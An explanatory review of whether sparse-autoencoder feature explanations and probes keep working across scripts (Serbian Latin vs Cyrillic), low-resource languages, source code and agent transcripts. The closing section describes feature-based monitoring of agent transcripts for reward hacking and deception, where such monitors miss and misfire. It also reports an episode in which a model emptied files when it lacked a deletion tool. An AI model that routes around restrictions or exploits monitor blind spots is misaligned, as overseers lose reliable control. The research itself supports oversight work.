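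In Kim and colleagues' study, the rule based on automated scores and the three experts got similar average scores for sorting features into five categories, but they made opposite errors. The rule's macro-F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, was 0.36, and the experts' scores were 0.37 to 0.41. The rule correctly identified 84% of the well-explained features and only 10% of the noisy ones, while the experts identified 55–75% of the well-explained features and 67–87% of the noisy ones.

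## Other languages and scripts

Researchers have directly measured how well published explanations hold on only one kind of unfamiliar text, foreign languages. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, checked whether Gemma 3 27B features with explanations on Neuronpedia still activated when the same sentence was in Serbian. Most other work on languages tests probes or studies features without their explanations.

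### Why Serbian

An English sentence and its translation can differ in vocabulary, grammar, alphabet and, slightly, in meaning, so if a feature is on for one and off for the other, any of these could be the cause. In Serbian, researchers can change only the alphabet, because people write the language in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a fixed table converts each into the other without loss. For example, "Beograd" and "Београд" are the same word, Belgrade. If a feature treats the two versions of a sentence differently, the cause can't be the meaning, the grammar or the choice of words.

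Karne used 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations. The sentences came from news, instructional texts and travel guides. Each had four versions: English, Russian, Serbian in Latin script and Serbian in Cyrillic. Each version was paired with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, which makes 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them, and two native speakers of each language checked the results. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases unchanged, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian, and corrected the rest, usually by changing one to three words.

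### How many features two versions share

The first test did not involve explanations. Karne recorded which SAE features were on at the last token of each text and compared the sets for two texts, $A$ and $B$, with the Jaccard index, the same ratio of shared to total features that Galichin and colleagues used for base and chat models:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

These are the averages across all layers:

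| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | Script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Everything except meaning | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | Everything | 0.13 |

If each text has 20 active features, an overlap of 0.39 means the two share about 11, and 0.13 means about 5. In the lower-middle layers, the overlap between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase peaked at 0.57, or 14 to 15 features out of 20. Many features therefore respond to content regardless of language. Overlaps were lower in Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs from a different group, but the pattern was similar.

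In 2024, Anthropic had already found SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) used SAEs to find features that respond to the same grammatical concept in languages with very different structures.

### How often features with explanations miss

For the second test, Karne selected features that were on for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. The two texts share only their meaning, so a feature that is on for both probably responds to content. Neuronpedia had explanations for four of the model's 62 layers, one set written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and another by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Another model then discarded features whose explanations were about spelling, formatting or a particular language. This removed a third of the Sonnet explanations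 and left ones like "Olympic athletes" and "musical instruments".

The miss rate for a version $c$ of the sentences, such as Serbian Cyrillic, is

$$\text{MR}_\ell(c) = \frac{1}{|P_\ell|} \sum_{(i,s) \in P_\ell} \mathbf{1}\big[\, i \notin F_\ell(s_c) \,\big]$$

Here $P_\ell$ is the set of selected pairs of a feature $i$ and a sentence $s$ at layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell(s_c)$ is the set of features on at the last token of version $c$. The formula gives the fraction of pairs in which the feature is off at that token. The total number of pairs ranged from 1,072 at layer 16 to 2,236 at layer 31.

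| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the average for the two Serbian versions was 30.1%, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. A feature with the explanation "political leaders" was on for a sentence about Hu's advice to developing countries in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but off in Serbian Cyrillic. Some features showed the reverse pattern, such as one for "diseases and conditions" that was off for a sentence about infectious diseases only in Serbian Latin. The ratio between the scripts at layer 53 was almost the same with the Gemini explanations (1.36).

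Smaller models did no better. In a late layer of Gemma 3 12B, the miss rate was 32.6% for Serbian and 10.0% for English paraphrases. In Gemma 3 1B, the rates were 53.8% and 5.9%, though with a wide margin of error.

Karne suggests that features work worst on the forms of text least common in a model's training data. English makes up 40–45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, while Russian makes up 6–7% and Serbian less than 0.3%, and most Serbian online is probably in Latin script. Miss rates rise in the same order. Four versions are too few to establish the cause, but the results are evidence against one alternative, that features get worse as text becomes less similar to the text Karne used to select them. If that were the cause, Serbian Cyrillic should have had an advantage, because the Russian text was also in Cyrillic.

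Cyrillic also takes more tokens, about 2.3 per Serbian word compared with 2.0 in Latin script and 1.2 for English. Differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in how many features the two Serbian versions of a sentence shared. Karne did not check how much they explained of the variation in miss rates.

The gap between the scripts widens with depth, possibly because later layers prepare the next token, which has to be in one script or the other. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) compared Hindi and Arabic sentences in their own scripts with the same sentences in Latin letters. A linear probe could barely distinguish the two scripts in early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but was almost always right in late layers. Replacing the output of just five attention heads, which move information between tokens, switched the model's Hindi from Latin letters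 to Devanagari. A late feature that responds to political leaders might therefore also help to write their names in a particular alphabet, although Gurgurov and colleagues tested neither Serbian nor SAE features.

### Whether the explanation fails or the feature does

The fourfold difference between English and Serbian is probably an overestimate. Karne selected features that were on for both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, then measured English and Russian misses on close rewordings of those texts. Serbian had no such advantage, so Karne treats the gap as an upper bound. Russian at least differs from English in both language and script, and the Serbian miss rate at layer 53 is about twice the Russian rate. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is more reliable because Karne used neither to select features.

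Reading only the last token probably adds misses too. A feature for airports might be on at the word "airport" and off by the end of the sentence. A monitor that took the feature's highest value anywhere in the text would catch this, but the miss rates don't cover that kind of monitor.

The larger problem is that the formula never uses the explanation. Explanations are used only in the earlier step that discards some features, and skipping this step made little difference. For Serbian Latin at layer 53, the miss rate was 24.3% without it and 25.6% with it. The change was largest at layer 16, from 14.4% to 20.8%, but the ratio between the scripts hardly changed at any layer. The experiment mainly measures whether a feature that is on in English and Russian is also on in Serbian, not whether its explanation predicted this.

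Karne checked this by hand for 60 misses. The explanation at least partly described the feature's top-activating examples in 92% of cases, but the concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. One feature with the explanation "news and politics" missed a sentence about suspected bird flu cases in Croatia and Denmark. In the other 42%, the feature had been on in English and Russian for some reason that its explanation left out, so the explanation had already failed in English.

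How much this affects the miss rate depends on how often the concept is present when the feature does come on, which nobody has checked. Suppose that it is present in 90% of those cases and in 58% of the misses, and that the overall miss rate is 30%. The miss rate among sentences that really contain the concept is then

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.58}{0.30 \times 0.58 + 0.70 \times 0.90} \approx 0.22$$

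If the concept is present equally often in both groups, the figure stays at 30%. (One person, who could see the layer and the script, made all 60 judgements, so the 58% is itself uncertain.)

The closest thing to a measure of false positives is how often the features were on for the unrelated sentences, which was 4–6% at layer 53 and 22–23% at layer 16. Nobody checked whether those sentences happened to contain the concept. The features selected at layer 16 still seem fairly general, and a feature that is on for a fifth of all sentences will often be on in Serbian by chance. Some of the increase in Serbian misses with depth may therefore come from later features being more specific.

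A related feature may also have activated in place of the missing one. The SAEs allow only about 20 active features at a time, and a Serbian sentence about a president might activate a general feature for politics instead of the one for political leaders. Karne lists this as an open question. If this happens, someone reading all the active features might still see roughly what the sentence was about, but an alarm tied only to the political-leaders feature would not go off.

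### Features tied to one language or one script

Some features respond to a language itself. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, looked for them in Llama 3.2 1B using text in 15 languages. For each feature they calculated the share of tokens it was on for in each language, scaled these shares to add up to 1, and took the entropy:

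$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{15} p'_k \ln p'_k$$

The entropy is 0 if the feature is on in only one language and about 2.7 if it is on equally often in all 15. To count as language-specific, a feature also had to be on in at least 98% of the examples in its language and less than half as often in every other language. Of about two million features, 540 qualified, most of them in the middle to late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early to middle layers, roughly where Karne found the greatest overlap between English and Russian.

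Andrylie and colleagues explained the 540 features with the Delphi method and scored the explanations on sentences in those languages. Average precision was 0.85, meaning that when a scorer used an explanation to predict that a feature was on, it was right 85% of the time. Average recall was 0.64, so the scorer missed about a third of the cases in which features were on. They attribute these misses to the top examples used to write the explanations. Explanations written this way are usually narrow, and here the examples often came from only one or a few languages. For instance, one feature that their method assigned to Japanese was also strongly on for parts of Bulgarian words.

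These figures look more reassuring than Karne's, but the test was easier because the explainer had seen examples in the same languages and the features were very common. Still, the precision suggests that explanations can work reasonably well outside English when the explainer has suitable text.

Script affects language-specific features much more than it affects features in general. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, used the same kind of entropy measure to find the features specific to a language, once from text in its own script and once from the same text in Latin letters. The overlap between the two sets was typically below 0.3, and the Latin-letter sets shared almost no features with English. Shuffling the words of a sentence usually changed the set much less. Larger models such as Llama 3 8B showed the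 same split even though they could translate the Latin-letter text well, so a failure to understand the text was not the cause.

Karne's overlap of 0.73 for the two Serbian scripts is consistent with this, because it covers every feature active at the last token, and most of those don't identify a language. Both Serbian scripts are also in everyday use, while Verma and colleagues generated their Latin-letter text automatically, including for languages that people rarely write that way. An explanation such as "Hindi text" may well be wrong for the Latin-letter Hindi that many people type in chats, even where features for the content of the message still work.

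### A shared feature may have no shared effect

A feature that is on in several languages doesn't necessarily do anything useful in them. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for features that make a model start translating. They used four combinations of languages and instructions, including Chinese to Japanese with no English, and found 22 features in Gemma 2 2B that were regularly on in all four. They doubled each feature or switched it off and measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic metric on which the unmodified model usually scored between 50 and 70.

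Only one of the 22 recurring features worked as expected. Doubling this feature, which is in layer 10, raised the score by 1.0 to 7.5 points in all 23 language combinations eventually tested, and switching it off lowered the score in all of them. Gemma 3 4B coincidentally also had 22 recurring features, and again only one had a consistent effect.

Some of the other features helped in one setting and hurt in another. Doubling one feature in layer 25 of Gemma 2 improved English-to-Chinese translation by 1.7 points and worsened Chinese-to-English translation by 5.7. Most had little effect in any setting, including the one where Nguyen and colleagues first found them, so they mostly had no role in translation to begin with, rather than losing one when the language changed. The one good feature in Gemma 2 is fairly strong evidence that a causal role can carry over to other languages, since both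 the model and its SAEs were trained mainly on English text.

### Harmfulness probes in languages with little training data

People who build probes to detect harmful requests often have labelled examples only in English or a few other widely used languages. Researchers disagree about whether such probes work for Swahili or Amharic, and the answer seems to depend mostly on which harmless requests the probe must distinguish from harmful ones.

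Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three chat models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages (those with plenty of text on the web) but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones. The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction from the high-resource languages by subtracting averages, as is done for the refusal direction. This direction still separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of them. So the models often answered harmful requests even though they had the information that the requests were harmful.

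However, the scores along this direction had shifted. Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower, so fewer of them passed a threshold chosen on English and similar languages. AUROC can't detect such a shift because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose that harmful requests in English score 2 on average and harmless ones score 0, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the threshold is 1. The probe misses 16% of harmful requests. If every score drops by 1 in another language, the probe misses 50% there, but the AUROC is 0.92 in both languages.

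One or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language were often enough to fix this problem by finding a better threshold. Aziz and colleagues also used a classifier of this kind, with 32 examples of each type, to decide when to add the harmfulness direction to a model's activations and when to remove it. With this steering, the models refused harmful requests 54.5 percentage points more often than harmless ones, compared with 33.6 points for the better of two existing methods.

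Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that a high AUROC here is partly a product of easy tests. Harmful requests and ordinary instructions differ in length, style and vocabulary, and a probe can separate them without detecting harm. Balani and Panda trained probes on English only and tested them in nine other languages under two conditions. In the easy one, the harmless prompts were unrelated instructions. In the hard one, they came from XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, along with unsafe prompts for contrast. These are some of the AUROCs for Qwen 2.5 7B:

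| Language | Unrelated harmless prompts | Similar-looking harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

In Amharic the probe was almost useless on the hard prompts, though nearly perfect on the easy ones. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, gave much the same results. (The description of the data calls both groups of XSTest prompts safe at one point. This looks like a slip, because the 200 contrast prompts in XSTest are unsafe.)

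Bad translation is the obvious alternative explanation, since a small machine translation model produced all the prompts. Balani and Panda translated them back into English and measured how closely the characters matched the originals. The match was almost equal for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, but the AUROC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Generally poor translation is therefore an unlikely cause. However, a single word can make the difference between a safe prompt and an unsafe one, and losing it would barely change an average over characters. Repeating the test with human translations would settle whether translation errors caused the drop.

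The number of tokens per word may also contribute. Telugu needs about eight tokens for each English word, so the information may be spread more thinly by the last token. But Hindi lost far less accuracy than Amharic, even though both need about five in Qwen. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda could not separate the effect of token counts from that of scarce training data.

Native speakers did correct the translations in Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, which covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The researchers calculated the average difference between unsafe and safe prompts in English, $r_{\text{en}}$, and in each other language, $r_\ell$, and asked how much of the English difference was left:

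$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

The figure was below 10% for every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. In several cases it was slightly negative, meaning that unsafe prompts scored a little lower than safe ones along the English direction. Rewriting the prompts in more natural local phrasing changed the results by at most about three percentage points.

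A small retained share is compatible with a high AUROC, because a small difference can still separate two groups if the scores within each group are close together, but a negative share contradicts it, at least roughly. Both teams tested Amharic and Swahili in Qwen 2.5 at neighbouring layers, and Oppong and colleagues got about −1% for each. The most likely cause of the disagreement is the prompts. Aziz and colleagues also used a direction from ten languages, not just English, but this probably isn't the reason, since Balani and Panda's English-only probes also transferred almost perfectly to easy prompts. A probe's high AUROC in a low-resource language is therefore weak evidence that it detects harm there, unless the harmless test prompts resemble the harmful ones.

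### Classifiers that combine many features

A classifier can take thousands of SAE features as input and learn their weights from labelled examples, so it needs no explanations. It may also be more reliable when single features stop working in another language, because other features can compensate.

In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic compared classifiers that used features with classifiers that used raw activations for detecting requests about biological weapons (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*). On a test set translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64, a feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one using raw activations. They presented the work as preliminary. Because the test set mixed languages with encodings, it's unclear how much of the advantage came from either. The sparse autoencoder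 (SAE) was also trained on data that was 90% biology. On prompts written by people, raw activations did slightly better in one of the comparisons.

Bricken and colleagues' classifiers also learned an irrelevant cue. In the synthetic training data, requests with instructions about academic formatting were mostly harmless, and one feature responded to these instructions. When the researchers added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both classifiers rated almost all of the prompts harmless. The features made this weakness easy to find but did not prevent it.

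*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (Goodfire, 2025) describes a deployed detector of personal data, such as names and addresses, in the English and Japanese messages that users send to Rakuten's AI agent. For privacy reasons, the interpretability company Goodfire trained its probes on synthetic messages and then tested them on real ones. Probes on SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B found more of the personal data than probes on raw activations did, and they lost less accuracy when moved from synthetic to real messages.

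Goodfire also compared the two kinds of probe by language, though only on synthetic data. SAE probes did better on Japanese and on mixed text, but not on English alone. The Japanese and English tests used different versions of the model and different SAEs, so language may not be the only reason for the difference. Goodfire had also included Japanese web text in the SAE's training data, so the Japanese result doesn't show how SAE probes perform on a language missing from that data. A smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned on the task matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal data, and beat them when partial matches counted.

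## Source code

No published study appears to have taken explanations written from web text and scored them on source code. Researchers have examined a few features on code in detail, built bug detectors from SAE features, and applied probes trained on one programming language to another. This evidence is mostly indirect, but it gives a fair idea of where explanations are likely to go wrong.

### What makes code difficult

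Programmers use ordinary words in technical senses. On a Unix system, a program can "execute" another program, which becomes its "child", and later "kill" it. A feature for violence that responds to these words would raise false alarms on harmless code. Some function names also give little hint of what the function does. In Python, `os.unlink` deletes a file, and a feature explained as "deleting files" may well not activate on it.

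Layout also affects what a program does. Moving a line of Python four spaces to the left, for example, can take it out of a loop. Buggy code often has no single wrong token. Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, describe a function that builds a database address and always adds a slash, even when no database name follows. The fix moves the slash inside the check for a name, and the two versions contain almost the same tokens.

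Many tokens in code, such as braces and semicolons, also carry little information. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, suggest that this may make it harder to find directions that steer a model. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on a vulnerability detector unrelated to the explainer agent of the same name, argues that syntax dominates the activations while signs of a vulnerability are faint and rare. An SAE trained only to reconstruct activations would then tend to drop those signs, much as the SAE trained on the Pile had no good feature for refusal.

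### The code-error feature

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described a feature of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to errors in code. In a Python function meant to add `left` and `right`, the feature activated where `right` was misspelt as `rihgt`. It also activated on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, but not on the same typo in walking directions in English. Besides typos, it activated on division by zero and on a request to repeat a word −1 times. In the dataset the researchers searched for examples, it also activated on array overflows, null pointers and programs that exited with an error code.

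These tests showed that "typos" would be too broad an explanation, because the feature ignored a typo in prose, and that "misspelt variable names in Python" would be too narrow. Someone who saw only the first example could have written either. Templeton and colleagues settled on "code error", but even this may be too broad. They suspected that many other features cover other kinds of error, and they had no good way to measure how often a feature misses text that fits its explanation. Nearly all the errors they list would stop a program or produce an error message, and the list doesn't include a program that runs smoothly but returns the wrong answer.

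The strongest examples can also mislead readers about what a feature usually responds to. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the best-known in the same work, is active mostly on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that features become less specific at weaker activations, but reply that the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour.

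In a few Python examples, steering the code-error feature also changed the model's output in ways that matched the feature's explanation. When the feature was set to three times its maximum on a correct program, the model made up an error message. When it was set to a large negative value on a faulty program, the model predicted the output that the program would have given without the bug. In one variant, the model also rewrote the function correctly, though this depended on details of the prompt.

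A second feature tracked what a function does instead of what it is called. It was on when a function named `bar` added two numbers, including when it did so by calling another function, and off when `bar` multiplied them. A feature can therefore reflect behaviour that isn't apparent from any single token, but a handful of short examples isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

### Detecting bugs with SAE features

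In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) searched Gemma 2 2B for features that predict whether the model will solve a programming problem. They used MBPP, a set of 1,000 short Python problems, and read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. They chose features using statistics rather than explanations. The feature that best predicted failure had an F1 score of 0.821, and they recommend using it to flag code that needs review.

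That score is less impressive than it looks, because the model failed about 70% of the problems. If a share $p$ of cases are positive, a detector that flags everything has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p}$$

With $p = 0.70$, this comes to 0.82. The table shows the same comparison for the other scores, including those of Melo and colleagues, whose datasets contain equal numbers of buggy and fixed functions.

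| Study | What the detector looks for | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tahimic and Cheng | Wrong programs, base model | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Tahimic and Cheng | Wrong programs, chat model | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Tahimic and Cheng | Correct programs, base model | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Melo and colleagues | Bugs in GitBug-Java | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Melo and colleagues | Bugs in Defects4J | 0.76 | 0.67 |
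| Melo and colleagues | Bugs in HumanEval (Java version) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Judging by the precision and recall that Tahimic and Cheng report, their error feature flagged about 98% of all programs. Its AUROC was only about 0.6, the same as for the feature that predicts correct code, which they consider unreliable. Its F1 score rose to 0.986 when they made the model's output more random, probably because almost every program was then wrong.

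Steering broke more programs than it fixed. Tahimic and Cheng strengthened a feature associated with correct code, which fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At the model's usual pass rate, that means about 28 programs fixed and 44 broken per 1,000. The feature does seem to help the model write correct code. When they removed its direction from the model's weights, 83.6% of the correct programs stopped working, compared with 19.0% when they removed an unrelated feature. They propose steering only when the error feature predicts a failure, but a feature that flags nearly everything would rarely prevent steering.

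Melo and colleagues got better results with a classifier that combines many features. They ran pairs of buggy and fixed Java functions through GPT-2 Small and a small Gemma model, picked the SAE features that differed most within pairs, and trained random forests on those features. The best classifiers beat three fine-tuned models on all three datasets. But GitBug-Java has only 90 bugs, so the score of 0.89 on that dataset comes from a test set of about 36 functions. Moving a classifier between datasets often lowered its score, even though all three are in Java. Melo and colleagues warn that the features may reflect superficial patterns.

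### From one programming language to another

The most encouraging evidence on transfer comes from research on security. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) built 48,000 pairs of programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python. Both programs in a pair do the same job, but one misuses cryptography in one of ten ways, such as using the broken hash function SHA-1 where the other uses SHA-256. As with refusal, the difference in average activations between the two sets of programs gives a direction for the repair.

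Across five models, the direction for a repair depended much more on the type of mistake than on the programming language. Directions for the same repair in different languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.69, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for different repairs in the same language. When Lu and colleagues steered each model with a single direction built from all the repairs, the share of secure choices in newly written programs rose by 5 to 15 percentage points.

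Shared vocabulary may account for some of the similarity, because names such as "SHA256" look much the same in all four languages. Names do help in matching tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared ways of matching items in seven programming languages, and SAE features did worse than plain string matching in all seven.

The low similarity between repairs also suggests that there is no single strong feature for "insecure code". *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) tested probes on five types of vulnerability and reports accuracies of 71–87%. The best layer was between 9 and 11 for four types and the last layer for the fifth, faulty certificate checks, so a monitor that reads only one layer could miss some types. Wendlinger and colleagues found that a model's activations often indicate a flaw while the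 model is writing it. They built security directions from Python, C/C++ and Java code, and report that these also work in other languages.

Probes for whether a program is correct transfer less well. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models solve the same problems in Python, C++ and Java, and trained probes on one language at a time. For comparison, they asked each model whether its program was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. These are the AUROCs:

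| Model | Score | Same language | Different language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probability of "Yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probe | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probability of "Yes" | 0.696 | 0.691 |

With gpt-oss, a change of language wiped out the probe's whole advantage over simply asking the model.

Much of what remained was information about the problem rather than the program. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in nine attempts out of ten and a hard one in one out of ten. A probe that detects only which problem is easy has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 programs, but it can't tell a correct program from an incorrect one for the same problem. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs for the same problem, every method they tried had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.64 under a change of language. With Qwen3-Coder,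 a probe applied to the problem before any code existed did as well as one applied to the finished program. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) similarly predicted success from the prompt alone with an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. Tahimic and Cheng's error feature also came from the prompt, so at best it predicts that a problem will be hard, rather than finding errors in the code.

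A change in the type of task can lower a probe's performance more than a change of programming language. Campos and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether a model's own verdict on a program was right. For gpt-oss, the AUROC fell from 0.774 to 0.668 when the language changed. It fell from 0.829 to 0.478, no better than chance, when the tasks changed from algorithmic puzzles to practical tasks that use software libraries, with all programs still in Python. This suggests that testing a monitor in several languages is not enough if all the test programs are competition puzzles.

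Almost no studies test whether a feature explained on prose behaves the same way on code. Templeton and colleagues mention features that respond both to code with security vulnerabilities and to abstract discussion of them. This is evidence that one feature can cover prose and code, but a monitoring alarm tied to such a feature would also go off for a security tutorial. The same ambiguity affects the "unsafe code" feature that is active in some coding-agent sessions, which the next section covers.

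### A controlled test for code

A direct test would keep a program's behaviour the same and change one other thing at a time, as the Serbian experiment did by changing only the alphabet. Take a feature that is on for English passages about deleting files and has the explanation "deleting files". The test could use these versions of a program:

| Version | What changes | What the result would reveal |
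|---|---|---|
| Python function `delete_files`, with comments | Nothing (the starting point) | Whether the explanation holds for code at all |
| The same function, named `f` | Names | Whether the feature relies on names |
| The same function without comments | Comments | Whether the feature relies on English in the comments |
| Java and C++ translations | Programming language | Whether the feature works across languages |
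| A function named `delete_files` that only lists the files | Behaviour | Whether the feature gives false positives |

Researchers would run every version to confirm what it does, then record the feature's highest activation anywhere in the program, since the last token may be just a brace. They would report a miss rate for each version that deletes files and a false positive rate for the one that only lists them. If the feature is on for the function that only lists files and off for the one named `f`, which deletes them, its explanation should be "text that mentions deleting files". They would need around 100 different programs per version and would have to repeat the test for many features.

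Most of what the full design needs already exists. Lu and colleagues made four structural variants of each program, and Campos and colleagues have the same set of coding problems in three languages. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) came closest to the full design in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, but they studied a correctness direction, not features with explanations. They inserted a single fault into correct Python programs, had a model rewrite the faulty versions without changing their behaviour, and ran the rewritten programs to check that they still failed in the same way.

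Their results also show a risk in relying only on edited programs. A direction built from programs with and without a single fault picked the correct one in 83.3% of new pairs, where chance is 50%. The researchers then used it to pick the correct program from four candidates for tasks in BigCodeBench, the source of the pairs. It succeeded in only 19.6% of cases, below the 25% expected by chance, while directions built from the benchmark's ordinary failed attempts averaged 56.7%. Adding the rewritten programs made no difference. Choosing a better layer raised the figure to 32.9%, so the choice of layer explains only part of the gap. Models' real mistakes differ from correct solutions in many ways at once, so a test of explanations would also need code that contains such mistakes.

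## Agents using tools

An agent transcript contains several kinds of text that rarely occur in web corpora. It usually opens with instructions about the model's role, a JSON description of each tool (the tool's schema), and a template for tool calls. Special markers separate the turns of the user, the model and the tools, and a tool's reply may be a web page, a table of database records or a long log. Transcripts can also be much longer than the 32-token passages given to Delphi's explainer. In τ²-Bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, a model may have to choose its next step after 5,000 to 16,000 tokens of such text, with 16 to 43 tools available.

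The opening boilerplate can determine what the model does. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) removed parts of it from 200 coding tasks for Qwen3-8B and measured how likely the model was to begin its reply with a tool call. With the full opening and a neutral verb such as "handle" in the request, the probability was 0.85. It was less than one in a million when the template was removed from the opening, and almost 1 when only the template was kept. A feature that responds to such a template may matter a great deal in an agent, but the web text used to explain the feature may contain no examples of the template.

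The model also writes part of the transcript, including tool calls that can delete a file or send an email.

Researchers have recorded and steered features in real agent sessions, and have applied probes trained on one set of tool-use tasks to another. But nobody appears to have measured how often features fail to activate on text in agent transcripts that matches their explanations, or activate on text that doesn't. Karne measured the first kind of error in Serbian.

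### Reading, writing fiction and acting

On a passage of web text, a model only reads. Suppose a feature is on for passages about lies and fraud, and its explanation is "deception". In an agent transcript, the same feature might be on because:

- the model is about to mislead the user
- a tool has returned a phishing email that the user wants summarised
- the user has asked for a story about a con artist
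- the model has noticed that a request is deceptive and is about to refuse it.

The explanation fits all four cases, but only the first is a reason for alarm. The explainer could not distinguish them because none of its examples showed the model acting. Templeton and colleagues' features for security vulnerabilities have the same problem.

A monitor could ignore the tokens in a tool's reply, since the model is only reading them. This helps only a little, because the model's own turns contain quotations, fiction and refusals as well as plans.

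### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, describes how the company used features to monitor agent transcripts during training. The transcripts came from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Anthropic trained the SAE on a snapshot of the model from the same stage, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Using this snapshot reduces the mismatch caused by reusing a base model's SAE.

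Anthropic picked features using pairs of contrasting texts, not by searching through explanations. It listed concepts such as reward hacking (gaming the score for a task), deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and an automated pipeline generated the pairs to find the features that correspond to each concept. For each sampled transcript, Anthropic took each feature's highest activation on any token and flagged the transcript if this value was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.

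Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. Anthropic discarded clusters in which a feature had activated for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. Staff reviewed the most concerning remaining clusters by hand.

Anthropic had to discard clusters, which confirms that the ambiguity arises in practice. The card doesn't give the number of transcripts this removed, so the false positive rate can't be calculated, and it doesn't estimate how much misbehaviour the features missed. The distinction between acting and reading also came from a language model that read the text, not from the activations. Longer transcripts also give a feature more chances to cross the threshold. If 1% of 1,000-token transcripts cross it by chance, roughly 10% of 10,000-token ones will.

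In one flagged episode, the model had to delete files as part of a code change, but a bug in the training environment had left it without a deletion tool. It decided to empty the files instead. While it considered this, a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic accepts that the solution was valid, but worries that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral.

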